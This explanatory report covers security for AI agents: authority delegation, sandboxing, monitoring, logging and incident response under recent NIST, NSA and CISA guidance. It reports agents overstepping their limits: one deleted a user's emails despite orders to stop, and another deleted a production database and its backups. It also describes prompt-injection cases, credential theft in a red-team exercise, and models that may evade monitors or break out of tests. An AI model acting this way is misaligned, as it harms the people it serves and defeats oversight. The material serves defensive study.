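The remedy is attenuation, which means that each agent can pass on no more authority than it received. The support agent would give the claims agent a token for up to $34 on order 4471, and the payment service would apply the lower of $34 and $500. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, as one way to carry such limits along a chain.

Attenuation doesn't address agents whose permissions are dangerous in combination. For example, one agent might be allowed to change delivery addresses and another to resend lost parcels. An attacker who deceived both could have goods sent to any address, even though each agent stayed within its own role. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for these combinations on paper before deployment, so that designers can change the roles or add an approval step.

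### What the standards still lack

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper in February 2026 asking how existing identity standards could apply to agents. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, the concept paper received about 650 responses, and Ryan Galluzzo of NIST said more of them favoured evolving current standards than replacing them. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains some of those standards, told NIST that people and agents place greater demands on identity systems than organisations have so far built them to meet.

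On 27 October, NIST followed with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), whose ten principles are summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have an identity traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. An agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to attempt. NIST expects organisations to need several controls together to stop a confused deputy, including delegation, least privilege and access decisions that don't depend on a model. It acknowledges that current standards and products don't fully satisfy every principle. NIST plans to test designs in its laboratory and publish a practice guide, but the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as collecting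 comments.

The practices of giving each agent a separate identity, using short-lived credentials, keeping secrets hidden and revoking access quickly apply to agents unchanged. Least privilege needs changes, because services have to check the customer and the task as well as the agent, and limit totals across many calls. A fixed role is not enough for an agent with open-ended tasks, though it might be if independent tests showed that agents with broad roles rarely used more authority than they needed, even under attack. If policies written for each task failed against adaptive attackers, or blocked too much legitimate work, organisations would have to limit agents to narrow tasks whose permissions they can set in advance.

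## Endpoint management and monitoring

The support agent can have its own account, but an agent on an employee's laptop usually uses the employee's account. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (January 2026) points out that coding agents run commands with the same permissions as their user. If a programmer can delete a shared folder or read the cloud keys saved on her laptop, her agent can too.

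Endpoint practices such as inventories, updates, and endpoint detection and response (EDR) work well against unauthorized programs and programs with known flaws. But an AI agent can do harm even if it is an approved, fully updated program that opens only files its user has permission to open.

### OpenClaw on employees' machines

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people install on their own computers and instruct through chat services such as WhatsApp and Slack. It usually calls an outside provider's model, keeps memory between sessions, and can add "skills", packages of instructions and code from a public registry called ClawHub.

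*Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), warns that the agent can open any file its user can, including the keys and tokens OpenClaw stores, unless the user turns on sandboxing. By late April 2026, a public catalogue listed more than 400 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, over 100 of them high-severity. The security company Koi found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub on 1 February and 824 by 16 February. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* (2026) quotes a researcher at the internet-scanning company Censys who counted more than 21,000 copies of OpenClaw open to the internet on 31 January. These figures do not show how many break-ins occurred.

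Microsoft (2026) advises organisations to treat OpenClaw as untrusted code with lasting credentials and to keep it off ordinary workstations. Anyone who needs to try it should use a separate computer or virtual machine, with dedicated accounts and no sensitive data.

An agent with this much access can cause trouble without an attacker. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, connected OpenClaw to her inbox and told it to ask before acting. *Incident 1542* (AI Incident Database, 2026) records her report that it tried to delete her emails without asking and ignored repeated commands to stop. The agent had lost her instruction when it compressed earlier text to save space. She could not stop it from her phone and said she had to run to the computer (PC Gamer, 2026).

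This description of the incident relies on Yue's own account. Conventional security tools would have detected nothing unusual, because she had installed the program herself and given it access to her email. Access that allowed reading but not deleting would have protected the inbox even after the agent lost the instruction.

### What inventories miss

Microsoft publishes searches that security staff can use to find OpenClaw. One looks through 30 days of EDR records for programs or commands containing "openclaw", "moltbot" or "clawdbot", all names for the same project. Others list skills installed from ClawHub and new extensions in code editors.

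A search by name finds only the agents that staff already know about. It would miss a renamed copy, a newer product or an agent that runs inside an ordinary browser, and it does not cover employees' own devices. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a participant in a NIST workshop on the difficulty of "not knowing who's using what systems where". The paper adds that employees who have an approved AI tool may still use a personal account with another service for some questions.

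An agent can be installed on an endpoint without the user's consent. On 17 February 2026, an attacker used a stolen publishing token to release an altered version of Cline, a coding assistant. GitLab's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) describes the only change, an added line that installed the newest version of the agent OpenClaw. According to OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, the rest of the package matched a genuine release and OpenClaw is a legitimate project. A malware scanner was therefore unlikely to flag OpenClaw itself.

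The altered version was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, though some may have been repeats or automated installations. It also relays an account that the attacker got the token because an AI program that sorted problem reports on GitHub followed an instruction hidden in a report's title.

Security staff can also look for an agent by the access it needs. Microsoft recommends listing the applications that have permission to read company email and files, and checking for new ones with high privileges. The retailer could use this method to find an agent on a home computer that reads a company mailbox through OAuth, but not an employee who pastes customer records into a chatbot.

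### Approved programs and updates

Application control lets only approved programs start. It can keep OpenClaw off the retailer's laptops, but it does much less to restrict a coding agent that the retailer has approved. The agent writes short programs and runs them with tools that programmers need, such as Python, and a rule that allows Python to run also allows nearly any script the agent writes.

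A list of permitted commands in the agent's own software has a similar weakness. NVIDIA explains that once a command starts another program, the agent's software cannot monitor or control it. An attacker can therefore reach a forbidden tool through a permitted one. Application control is more useful for deciding which skills and extensions an agent may install. Microsoft recommends restricting their sources, pinning approved versions and reviewing each update.

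Developers fix security flaws in AI agents through updates, as they do for other software. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes flaws in its coding agent, Claude Code, that outsiders reported between mid-2025 and January 2026. One flaw let a setting in a stranger's code folder run a command as Claude Code started, before the user could say whether they trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code read such settings only after the user agrees to trust the folder.

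However, an update does not remove instructions that an attacker has planted in an agent's memory. In IMDA's example, the attacker plants one instruction to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing financial reports, and another to export any such collection to an outside backup. Each might look reasonable alone, but together they cause the agent to leak the company's accounts the next time someone requests a report.

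IMDA and Microsoft advise organisations to be prepared to rebuild an agent's environment from a clean copy, and to do so promptly after suspicious behaviour. Staff have to check the agent's saved memory before restoring it, because the backup may contain planted instructions.

### Sandboxing an agent on a laptop

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests the security of AI systems by attacking them, considers three controls mandatory for coding agents and recommends six more.

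| Control | Status | What it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Block connections except to known destinations | Mandatory | Sending data out, or giving an attacker remote control |
| Block writing outside the project folder | Mandatory | Planting commands in files that the computer runs automatically |
| Block changes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are | Mandatory | Adding commands that run outside the sandbox |
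| Block reading outside the project folder | Recommended | Finding keys and private files |
| Sandbox the whole code editor and everything it starts | Recommended | Escaping through an add-on |
| Run the agent in a virtual machine | Recommended | Attacking the core of the laptop's operating system |
| Ask the user every time an action would break the isolation rules | Recommended | Using an old approval for a new attack |
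| Supply only the secrets that the task needs | Recommended | Stealing every key on the laptop |
| Delete and recreate the sandbox regularly | Recommended | Finding secrets and code left over from earlier work |

The ban on writing outside the project folder protects files such as .zshrc, which contains commands that run whenever a programmer opens a terminal. An agent that could edit this file could add a command that later runs outside the sandbox. Configuration files need a separate rule because many are inside the project folder, where the agent may otherwise write freely. NVIDIA wants only the user to edit them, by hand, with no option to approve a change the agent proposes.

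The operating system should enforce these limits, because its rules cover every program the agent starts, directly or indirectly. They also hold when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In an exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic's safeguards in the model check for departures from what the user wants, but here the user had entered the instruction. Blocking access to the credentials file or limiting outside connections would have stopped the theft.

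A sandbox may not cover everything an agent does. Anthropic warns that one of Claude Code's sandbox options covers only shell commands, while file tools and some add-ons still run directly on the laptop. Any sandbox that lets the agent edit a project also lets it damage that project. The files the agent reads still go to the model provider, so sandboxing does not stop the retailer's customer records from leaving the laptop.

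### Why people approve without reading

Many agents ask the user before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of these requests. It also reports that people pay less attention to each request as requests increase, and that this fatigue appeared within weeks of the product's release. The approval rate could still be reasonable if nearly all the requests were harmless, but Anthropic does not say how many approved actions caused harm.

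Sandboxing reduces the number of permission requests because the agent needs no permission for work inside the boundary. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced these requests by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. At that rate, a programmer who used to receive 100 requests a day would receive 16, and could give each one about six times as much attention. The figure measures only the number of interruptions, so it does not show that people judged the remaining requests better.

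NVIDIA advises against remembering a user's approval, because permission to edit .zshrc for a good reason could later let an attacker edit it. But asking every time would exhaust users if the agent often needed exceptions, so NVIDIA suggests four tiers to keep requests rare: a company list of forbidden actions that no user can override, free use of the project folder apart from configuration files, a few named exceptions, and a request to the user for anything else.

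The user also has to understand the request. A programmer can usually judge a shell command, but a member of the retailer's support staff may not be able to. Anthropic instead chose a fixed boundary for its office product, Claude Cowork, which runs the agent's code in a virtual machine that can reach only the folders the user has selected.

Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. This kind of supervision depends on someone noticing when the agent goes wrong, which is harder with several agents at once. For serious or irreversible actions, IMDA recommends a system control that makes the agent wait for approval, and testing what happens when the person refuses. Telling the agent to ask first, as Yue did, does not replace that control.

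### What EDR records

EDR records which programs start, which files they create or change, and which network connections they make. It usually also records the account and the exact command. Microsoft's searches for OpenClaw use all of this data. One flags an agent that starts a shell or a download tool, and another flags an agent that begins accepting connections from other machines.

These events can be useful leads, but a coding agent also starts shells and downloads packages in normal work. Microsoft tells analysts to prioritize cases where the new program also opens stored credentials, installs software or contacts an unusual destination. Even so, it warns that an attacker using an agent's valid credentials often leaves records that resemble legitimate automation.

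Suppose a programmer asks her agent to delete some old test files. The next day, a hidden instruction in a downloaded document makes the agent delete files she needs. EDR records the same agent, account and type of command on both days. The two deletions differ in the text that led to them, which EDR does not normally collect.

EDR on the server that runs the retailer's support agent has the same gap. When the agent issues a refund, EDR records a connection from the harness to the outbound proxy, and a wrongful $34 refund produces the same record as a proper one. EDR would still help if an attacker broke into the harness and started a new program there.

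Stronger isolation can make EDR less useful. Anthropic says that security teams evaluating Claude Cowork asked why their EDR could not see inside it. The virtual machine that isolated the agent also blocked the EDR, which could detect only that a virtual machine was running. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. An organisation that sets up its own virtual machine for an agent can install EDR inside it, and Microsoft recommends using EDR to monitor machines that run agents.

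### Records of prompts, actions and reasoning

To distinguish a proper refund from a wrongful one, the retailer needs records from the harness as well as from the machine.

| Record | What it could reveal about a wrongful refund |
|---|---|
| Complete prompt, including retrieved documents | A hidden command, or a document with the wrong refund policy |
| Tool calls and their results | Which order the agent looked up, and what the database returned |
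| Model version, settings and standing instructions | Whether the fault began after a change |
| Stated reasoning | The explanation that the model produced before requesting the refund |

Software does not always keep such records by default. OpenClaw writes its logs to a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart, and IMDA advises users to move them somewhere permanent. NVIDIA proposes that agents write their audit logs in OCSF, a common format for security events, which would make them easier to combine with records from other tools.

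More detailed records expose more private information. The support agent's prompts contain names, addresses and complaints, and the prompts of an agent on a laptop may contain anything the employee has opened. Even with names removed, timestamps and details of an agent's activity can sometimes identify its user, according to research cited by Rao and colleagues. Some monitoring systems show analysts only summaries of many conversations, which protects individuals better, but a summary may omit the one message that contained a hidden command. The retailer could keep complete prompts for a short period, limit who can read them, and keep only tool calls and model versions for longer.

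A record of an attack can also expose other models to it. After the phishing exercise, Anthropic staff shared the working prompt on Slack, then realised that some of the company's agents read messages there. They added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up. If the retailer uses a model to review its logs, that model will read the same hidden commands that the support agent read.

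Stated reasoning is the hardest of these records to interpret. It can reveal a problem early, for example if the model writes that a refund would be the quickest way to close a ticket. But a model produces its reasoning in the same way as the rest of its text, so the explanation is not guaranteed to match what caused the action. According to research that Rao and colleagues review, early results from monitoring reasoning are promising, but models may behave differently when they detect monitoring. An investigator can treat suspicious reasoning as grounds to look further, but harmless reasoning does not clear an action that the other records show to be wrong.

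### Why most alerts are false

When harmful actions are rare, most of a monitor's alerts are false, as with injection filters. Suppose a company's agents take one million actions a day, ten of which are harmful. A monitor that detects 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would raise about 1,000 false alerts a day and about ten true ones.

- True alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 = about 1,000

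The company would get about 1,010 alerts a day, and only about one in 100 would be true. Checking them all at five minutes each would take 84 hours, a full day's work for more than ten analysts. Detecting every harmful action would add only 0.1 true alerts a day. For half of the alerts to be true, the monitor would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 100,000 harmless actions.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks commands in place of the user. According to Anthropic's published figures, it blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of actions in which the agent oversteps its task. At those rates, if ten of a million actions were harmful, the classifier would block about 4,000 harmless actions and catch about eight of the harmful ones. Anthropic presents it as one layer inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for the sandbox. A block takes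 less staff time than an alert if no analyst has to investigate it.

The retailer's support agent takes far fewer actions. With 1,000 tickets a day and four actions on each, the monitor in the example would raise about four false alarms a day. If harmful actions were as rare as in the example, one would occur about every 25 days. One person could check four alerts a day. But nobody saw the EDR alert in the GeoServer break-in, and a person who gets 100 false alarms for each real problem might stop looking closely.

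A second check can help if it relies on different evidence. If it confirmed 90% of the larger company's true alerts and only 1% of the false ones, about nine true alerts and ten false ones would remain each day. The retailer could compare each refund with the delivery record and earlier refunds on the same order. A second model that read the same prompt would probably help less, because the text that misled the first model might mislead it too.

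### What NIST found about monitoring

NIST AI 800-4, written by Rao and colleagues and published in March 2026, is the most complete survey of these problems. NIST held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33, 26 and 157 attendees from government, companies, universities and civil society. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements into six kinds of monitoring and into gaps, barriers and open questions. NIST staff also reviewed 87 papers and classified excerpts from them in the same way.

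| Kind of monitoring | What it checks | Main gaps and barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Few agreed baselines or reliable sets of correct answers; gradual decline is hard to detect |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | Logs scattered across many machines; costs beyond computing are hard to track |
| Human factors | Whether the system is clear to people and its output is good | Little knowledge of who uses a system, how and why; little research on how people and AI affect each other |
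| Security | Whether the system resists attack and misuse | Deceptive behaviour is hard to detect |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Little tracking of breaches of terms of service; complicated and changing rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system benefits society | No settled measures of benefit; incident records miss widely spread harm; downloaded models are hard to follow |

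Whatever kind of monitoring they use, organisations lack trusted guidelines and standards for methods and tools, have few established ways to share information about incidents, and cannot directly inspect much of a model, including its reasoning. The survey also lists cost, a shortage of qualified staff and competitive pressure as barriers.

Security has only one entry of its own in the table, partly because the survey lists problems such as incident reporting under the general gaps. The survey reports what practitioners and researchers said, and did not test monitoring tools or rank the gaps by harm. The workshops took place about six months before OpenClaw appeared, so the findings may understate the problem of agents on employees' machines. The list is better evidence of what organisations do not yet know how to do than of how often monitoring fails.

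### When the provider holds the logs

If the retailer calls a provider's model, it can record every prompt it sends, every output it receives and every tool call its harness makes. But unless the provider tells it, the retailer cannot know whether the provider has changed the model or its filters, who at the provider has read the prompts, or whether other customers have received the same attack. Participants in NIST's workshops called this "information asymmetry in monitoring".

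Providers lack information too. A provider could notice the same hidden command in prompts from 50 companies, but it might not know that the resulting refunds were wrongful. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that developers do not know how customers use their models unless deployers monitor that use and share what they find. Anthropic says its servers cannot distinguish Claude Cowork's requests from those of any other program that uses its service. It therefore had to put a check on the user's machine to reject requests carrying an attacker's key.

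Combining the retailer's records with the provider's can be difficult. Logs may contain personal data that the law does not allow a company to share without consent, and the provider may have promised its business customers confidentiality. The retailer should keep its own copy of everything that passes through its gateway and, before signing a contract, ask the provider to give notice of model changes. Prompts from an agent on an employee's laptop do not pass through that gateway, so unless the retailer also collects logs from the laptop, the provider may hold the only lasting copy.

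Updates, rebuilding from a clean copy and sandboxing work for agents without changes, as long as the sandbox covers everything the agent starts. Inventories and application control must be extended beyond programs to cover skills, extensions and access to company accounts, and EDR must be combined with records of prompts and tool calls. Asking a person to approve every action does not work for agents that act hundreds of times a day, though it can still work for a few serious actions. Organisations could rely more on monitoring if independent tests in ordinary workplaces showed that a monitor caught most harmful actions and wrongly flagged no more than about one harmless action in 100,000. If such tests showed that monitors missed most harmful actions even with complete records, organisations would have to depend almost entirely on limits set in advance.

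## Responding to incidents

Monitoring often reveals a failure only after the harm has started, so organisations also need a plan for stopping an agent, finding out what happened and returning the agent to service. NIST's guide SP 800-61 is a common model for such plans. Its older editions divided the work into four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. The current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61r3, by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues), treats incident response as part of everyday risk management and spreads it across the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) (NIST, 2025).

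At a NIST workshop in May 2026, Robert Saul of AWS argued that organisations deploy AI systems faster than they update their response plans. According to the talk's abstract (NIST, 2026), he considers the four phases of incident response proven but thinks each needs rethinking when the target is a model or an agent. An incident at the retailer shows where the usual steps need changing.

Suppose the retailer has let its support agent save short notes to read before later tickets, such as "the courier is running two days late". At 3 p.m. on Monday, a customer's message contains a hidden false statement that the company has dropped its 30-day limit on returns, and the agent saves this as a note. It then starts refunding orders that are months old. Some of the money goes to accounts the attacker controls, and some to honest customers who asked in case they could still get a refund. At 10 a.m.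 on Wednesday, someone in finance notices. By then the agent has paid 60 refunds it should have refused, averaging $40 each, for a total of $2,400.

### Stopping every copy of the agent

Responders contain an ordinary break-in by disconnecting the affected server. But the retailer runs four copies of its agent, each on its own server, and all of them read the same notes, so disconnecting one server would leave three copies paying refunds.

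ExecutiveGov reports that participants in the NIST workshop saw this problem with agents in general. Because an agent can use several tools and connected services, isolating one machine may not stop it. They wanted more attention to revoking credentials and to containment based on what an agent is authorised to do. The retailer has several options:

| First move | What it stops | What continues |
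|---|---|---|
| Disconnect one server | One copy of the agent | Refunds by the other three copies |
| Stop all four copies | Everything the agent does | Misuse of any credential that has leaked; about 1,000 tickets a day now need people |
| Revoke the agent's identity | New access tokens for every copy | Use of tokens already issued, for up to five minutes |
| Withdraw the refund permission at the payment service | Refunds by every copy | Replies to customers, which may repeat the false policy |

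Withdrawing the refund permission stops the loss with the least disruption. If the team also blocks access to the notes, the agent can keep answering general questions while people handle refunds. But if the team suspects that customer records have leaked too, it should stop all four copies of the agent.

Saul recommends working out these choices before an incident, in a decision tree that covers what staff can isolate without breaking production and what doing nothing would cost. In this case, that cost is about $56 an hour at the rate so far, and more if the attacker opens extra accounts.

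Agents can also act too quickly for a person to work through a decision tree. BeyondTrust, an identity-security company, found that coding agents requested about 1.28 million commands in four weeks in response to roughly 132,000 prompts, or almost ten commands per prompt. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* reports the finding in its summary of an article that BeyondTrust sponsored on the news site BleepingComputer. The retailer could set the payment service to suspend the agent's refunds automatically if they passed twice the usual daily total.

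Some credentials are beyond the retailer's direct control. The same article describes a leak at OpenCode, which told some users of its hosted service that their keys for outside providers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been exposed. OpenCode said the leak affected 1.4% of users. Some reported unauthorised charges from hundreds of dollars to $1,700 in one night. Only the provider that issued a key can cancel it, and the account holder who has to request this may not know about the leak. If the retailer's harness might have leaked the retailer's key for the model provider, someone has to revoke the key with that provider.

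### Finding out what happened

Responders try to preserve evidence before they change anything, because a restart erases whatever a machine holds only in memory. On the retailer's servers, that could include the prompt of a ticket in progress. The team should copy each server's memory and the agent's notes before stopping or rebuilding anything.

Logs can also disappear quickly. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone* (2026), Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue describes investigations into employees' unapproved use of AI. She says firewall records of connections to AI services are likely to be the first evidence lost, often before her team arrives. Some clients have searched for three days before reporting that they could not find the logs or had never stored them. Wityak gives no count of such cases, and her company sells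 incident response services.

CISA's guidance for US federal agencies is a useful minimum. According to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* (2026), agencies should keep logs immediately searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. CISA also warns that a log can be useless in an investigation if it arrives late, has unreliable timestamps or survives only as a summary. The retailer could still delete complete prompts sooner to protect customers' privacy, but it should suspend deletion as soon as someone declares an incident.

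With ordinary software, an investigator can often confirm a cause by repeating the input that led to the fault. Workshop participants warned that this is harder with AI systems because they may produce different outputs under similar conditions. Suppose the false note leads to a wrongful refund in 30% of runs. If an investigator replays the ticket five times, the agent has a 17% chance of behaving correctly every time, and the investigator might wrongly rule out the note. If the provider has changed the model since Monday, the replay also tests a different system.

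Investigators therefore have to rely more on what the agent recorded at the time. The National Law Review reports that the practices published by NIST, the NSA and CISA in October include keeping records of the actions and tool calls that a system's controls rejected. Rejected attempts can reveal more than successful ones. For example, if the agent had requested a $400 refund on Monday evening and the payment service had refused it, that request might lead the team to the first affected ticket and the attacker's account.

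The retailer could use a model to search two days of tickets for other wrongful refunds. CISA treats such output as derived data, not as an authoritative record. The October practices call for people to verify the key facts and for models from outside the family that caused the incident to run a cross-check. A person should compare the model's list with the payment service's records before the retailer asks any customer to return money.

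### Repairing what can be repaired

After a conventional break-in, responders remove whatever the attacker left behind and patch the flaw that let them in. The retailer can remove what the attacker left by deleting the false note and checking the other notes, including those the agent wrote after reading the false one.

The company cannot patch the model's tendency to follow instructions in a customer's message, but it can change the software that let one manipulated reply lead to 60 refunds. It could stop the agent from writing notes, or have staff approve each note before the agent uses it on other tickets. The payment service could check the purchase date against the 30-day limit and reject late refunds, even if the agent has the policy wrong.

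The October practices also recommend investigating similar agents to find out whether they were involved in the incident or have the same failure of controls. If the retailer has a second agent that handles exchanges and saves notes in the same way, that agent needs the same repair even if nobody has attacked it yet.

### Restoring the agent without restoring the fault

Restoring Sunday's backup would remove the false note, but it would also bring back the same model, standing instructions and permission to write notes. The attacker could then send Monday's message again and get the same result. Restoring a clean copy of ordinary software and installing the patch usually repairs the damage and fixes the vulnerability, but here the retailer has to restore the clean copy with tighter limits around the model.

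The agencies recommend rebuilding from verified baselines, which are known-good copies of the weights, harness code, container images and tool settings. Before restarting an agent, operators should check that monitors, logs, outbound allowlists, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms work. They should also verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

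The retailer needs to run two replay tests. The first sends the payment service a refund request for an old order, which the service should refuse every time because it is conventional software. The second replays the malicious message through the agent, but this gives weaker evidence because even hundreds of clean runs can miss a rare failure. The retailer should therefore base its decision to restart mainly on the payment service's check, and could have people approve refunds for the first few days.

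Recovery also depends on keeping backups out of the agent's reach. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that in May an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted an entire production database and its backups. The company's chief executive claimed that the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without a user's confirmation. Protecting backups with separate credentials that the agent never receives would prevent it from deleting them, whether or not an attacker is involved.

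### When the AI system is the source

The retailer's case is a cybersecurity incident because an attacker used the company's system against it. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) distinguishes such attacks, which target a system or its information, from SI control incidents, in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's limits.

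The definition covers an operator's implicit limits as well as its written ones. The harm need not involve computers. The agencies' examples are moving machinery in unauthorised ways, contacting outsiders without permission and making unauthorised payments. They also define a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The two kinds of incident can overlap, as these versions of the retailer's case show:

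| What happens | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden command makes the agent issue 60 wrongful refunds | Yes | No, because an attacker instructed it |
| With no attacker involved, the agent ignores the 30-day limit to close tickets faster | Perhaps, if this breaks a security or acceptable-use policy | Yes, if the actions are significant |
| With no attacker involved, the agent breaks into the courier's system to find a parcel | Yes, with the courier as the target | Yes, with the agent as the source |
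| With no attacker involved, the agent tries to pay out $5,000 and the payment service refuses | Perhaps | Probably a near-miss |

Excluding prompt injection and models with a deliberately planted backdoor separates two causes that need different remedies, even though the operator never wanted the action in either case. If an attacker caused the wrongful refunds, the retailer can block the accounts involved and limit what messages can influence. If the agent ignored the policy by itself, there is no attacker to block, and the model's developer needs to know because every copy may behave the same way.

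### The October 2026 practices

NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for control incidents on 16 October 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the practices draw on NIST's SP 800-61r3 and its AI centre's experience running secure tests of advanced models.

| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Build organisational and personnel readiness. | Use machines for a single run where possible; score incidents by severity; hold drills; give outsiders a way to report what an agent has done |
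| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure the monitors. | Watch the model, harness, machine and network; keep agents away from the logs |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence. 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity. | Preserve weights and environments as far as the investigation needs them; pause similar agents |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming. | Patch or report the flaws that the agent exploited; record the remaining risk |
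| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly. | Give timelines and transcripts to the affected parties' responders; report near-misses |

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as saying it particularly has in mind unreleased agents with reduced safeguards and other high-risk, non-public systems. The agencies add that the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. A support agent that issues small refunds is very different from these systems, but much of the advice is ordinary incident response and costs the retailer little to adopt.

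Some of the practices cover problems that a conventional response plan would not. One is to place a "canary", or decoy, where an agent has no reason to go. The retailer could put a fake administrator password on a server outside the agent's permitted area. Any attempt to use the password would reveal that the agent had crossed a boundary. Operators should also test their monitors by attacking them, and treat the text a monitor reads as a possible attack on the monitor.

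The agencies also want operators to shut agents down when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. For the retailer, a broken log server could then halt refunds even if the agent was working properly. That is reasonable for an agent with powerful tools, but the retailer might prefer to let its agent keep answering general questions during the outage.

"Training-safe recovery" applies to incidents during a model's training. Suppose an agent earns a reward for completing a task by breaking out of its test environment. Resuming training without removing that reward would strengthen the behaviour. Penalising only the break-outs that a monitor caught could instead teach the model to avoid the monitor. Under the practices, developers should design recovery to avoid both effects. The retailer would face a small version of this problem if it trained its model further on past tickets, because it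 would need to remove the 60 wrongful refunds from the training data.

### Objections to the definition

BeyondTrust's expert, whose article Lebanon24 summarises, objects that the exclusion for prompt injection is hard to apply because, when an incident begins, nobody usually knows what led the agent to act. The investigator has an identity, its permissions and a record of actions. The expert therefore recommends first asking whose credentials the agent used, and then why it acted. He or she also suggests measuring readiness by how quickly an organisation can list every credential an agent can use and distinguish a user's actions from those the agent took in that user's name.

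BeyondTrust sells identity security, so this advice suits its business, but the retailer's case supports the objection. On Wednesday morning, the finance department knows only that the agent is paying refunds it should refuse. The team may need hours to find the hidden text, and might never find it if the agent shortened the note or somebody deleted the original message.

The uncertainty does little harm at first, because the team should withdraw the refund permission and preserve the logs either way. It matters more when the retailer reports the incident. If organisations cannot tell injected actions from uninstructed ones, or classify doubtful cases in whichever way is less embarrassing, counts of control incidents will be a poor measure of how often agents misbehave without an attacker. A category for incidents of unknown cause would help.

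Parnes (2026) makes a different complaint in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, arguing that the practices leave out the third parties, both people and organisations, that an agent harms. Parnes is the chief operating officer of Mitiga, another security vendor.

Under the eighth practice, operators should notify every party whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those that were not its final target. But the agencies wrote the practices mainly for the organisation that runs the agent, not for one that finds it in its systems. The practices are voluntary, so an operator that waits for months breaks no rule in the document, although the law may require it to report sooner.

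### How long affected parties wait

Parnes supports the argument with delays of 84 days in an Australian case involving a Medicare portal (18 June to 10 September 2026), 72 days in a case involving Anthropic, and about four months in one involving Google. Parnes chose these cases to make a point, so they are not a fair sample.

A larger collection gives a similar figure. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports on a ledger kept by the AI-security company Manifold Security. By 30 October, the ledger listed 59 publicly reported incidents in which an agent took harmful actions its operator did not intend. The incidents took place between July 2025 and September 2026, and the median time from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% named the exact model and version.

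The ledger contains only incidents that became public, so it cannot show how long companies take to disclose on average or how many never do. It also measures delay from the agent's first action, which combines the time a company takes to notice an incident with the time it then takes to announce it. A company that takes 60 days to notice and ten to announce needs better monitoring, while one that notices on the first day and waits 69 more needs a disclosure deadline. Disclosures would be more useful if they gave the dates of the first harmful action, its detection, the first notice to affected parties and the public announcement.

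Companies have some reason to delay telling the public, because an early announcement could help others exploit an unfixed flaw. That reason is much weaker for a private notice to the affected party, which may need to replace stolen credentials immediately. After the second of the two attacks on LiteLLM in 2026, the thieves began testing stolen cloud keys within about four and a half hours.

When notice comes late, the affected party may also have lost its own evidence. Suppose a company keeps firewall logs for 30 days and learns that someone else's agent entered its network 84 days ago. The logs from the first 54 days, including those of the entry, are gone. Six months of searchable logs, CISA's baseline for federal agencies, would cover all three of Parnes's cases. But many companies keep less, and a company cannot know in advance which logs it will need after an intrusion.

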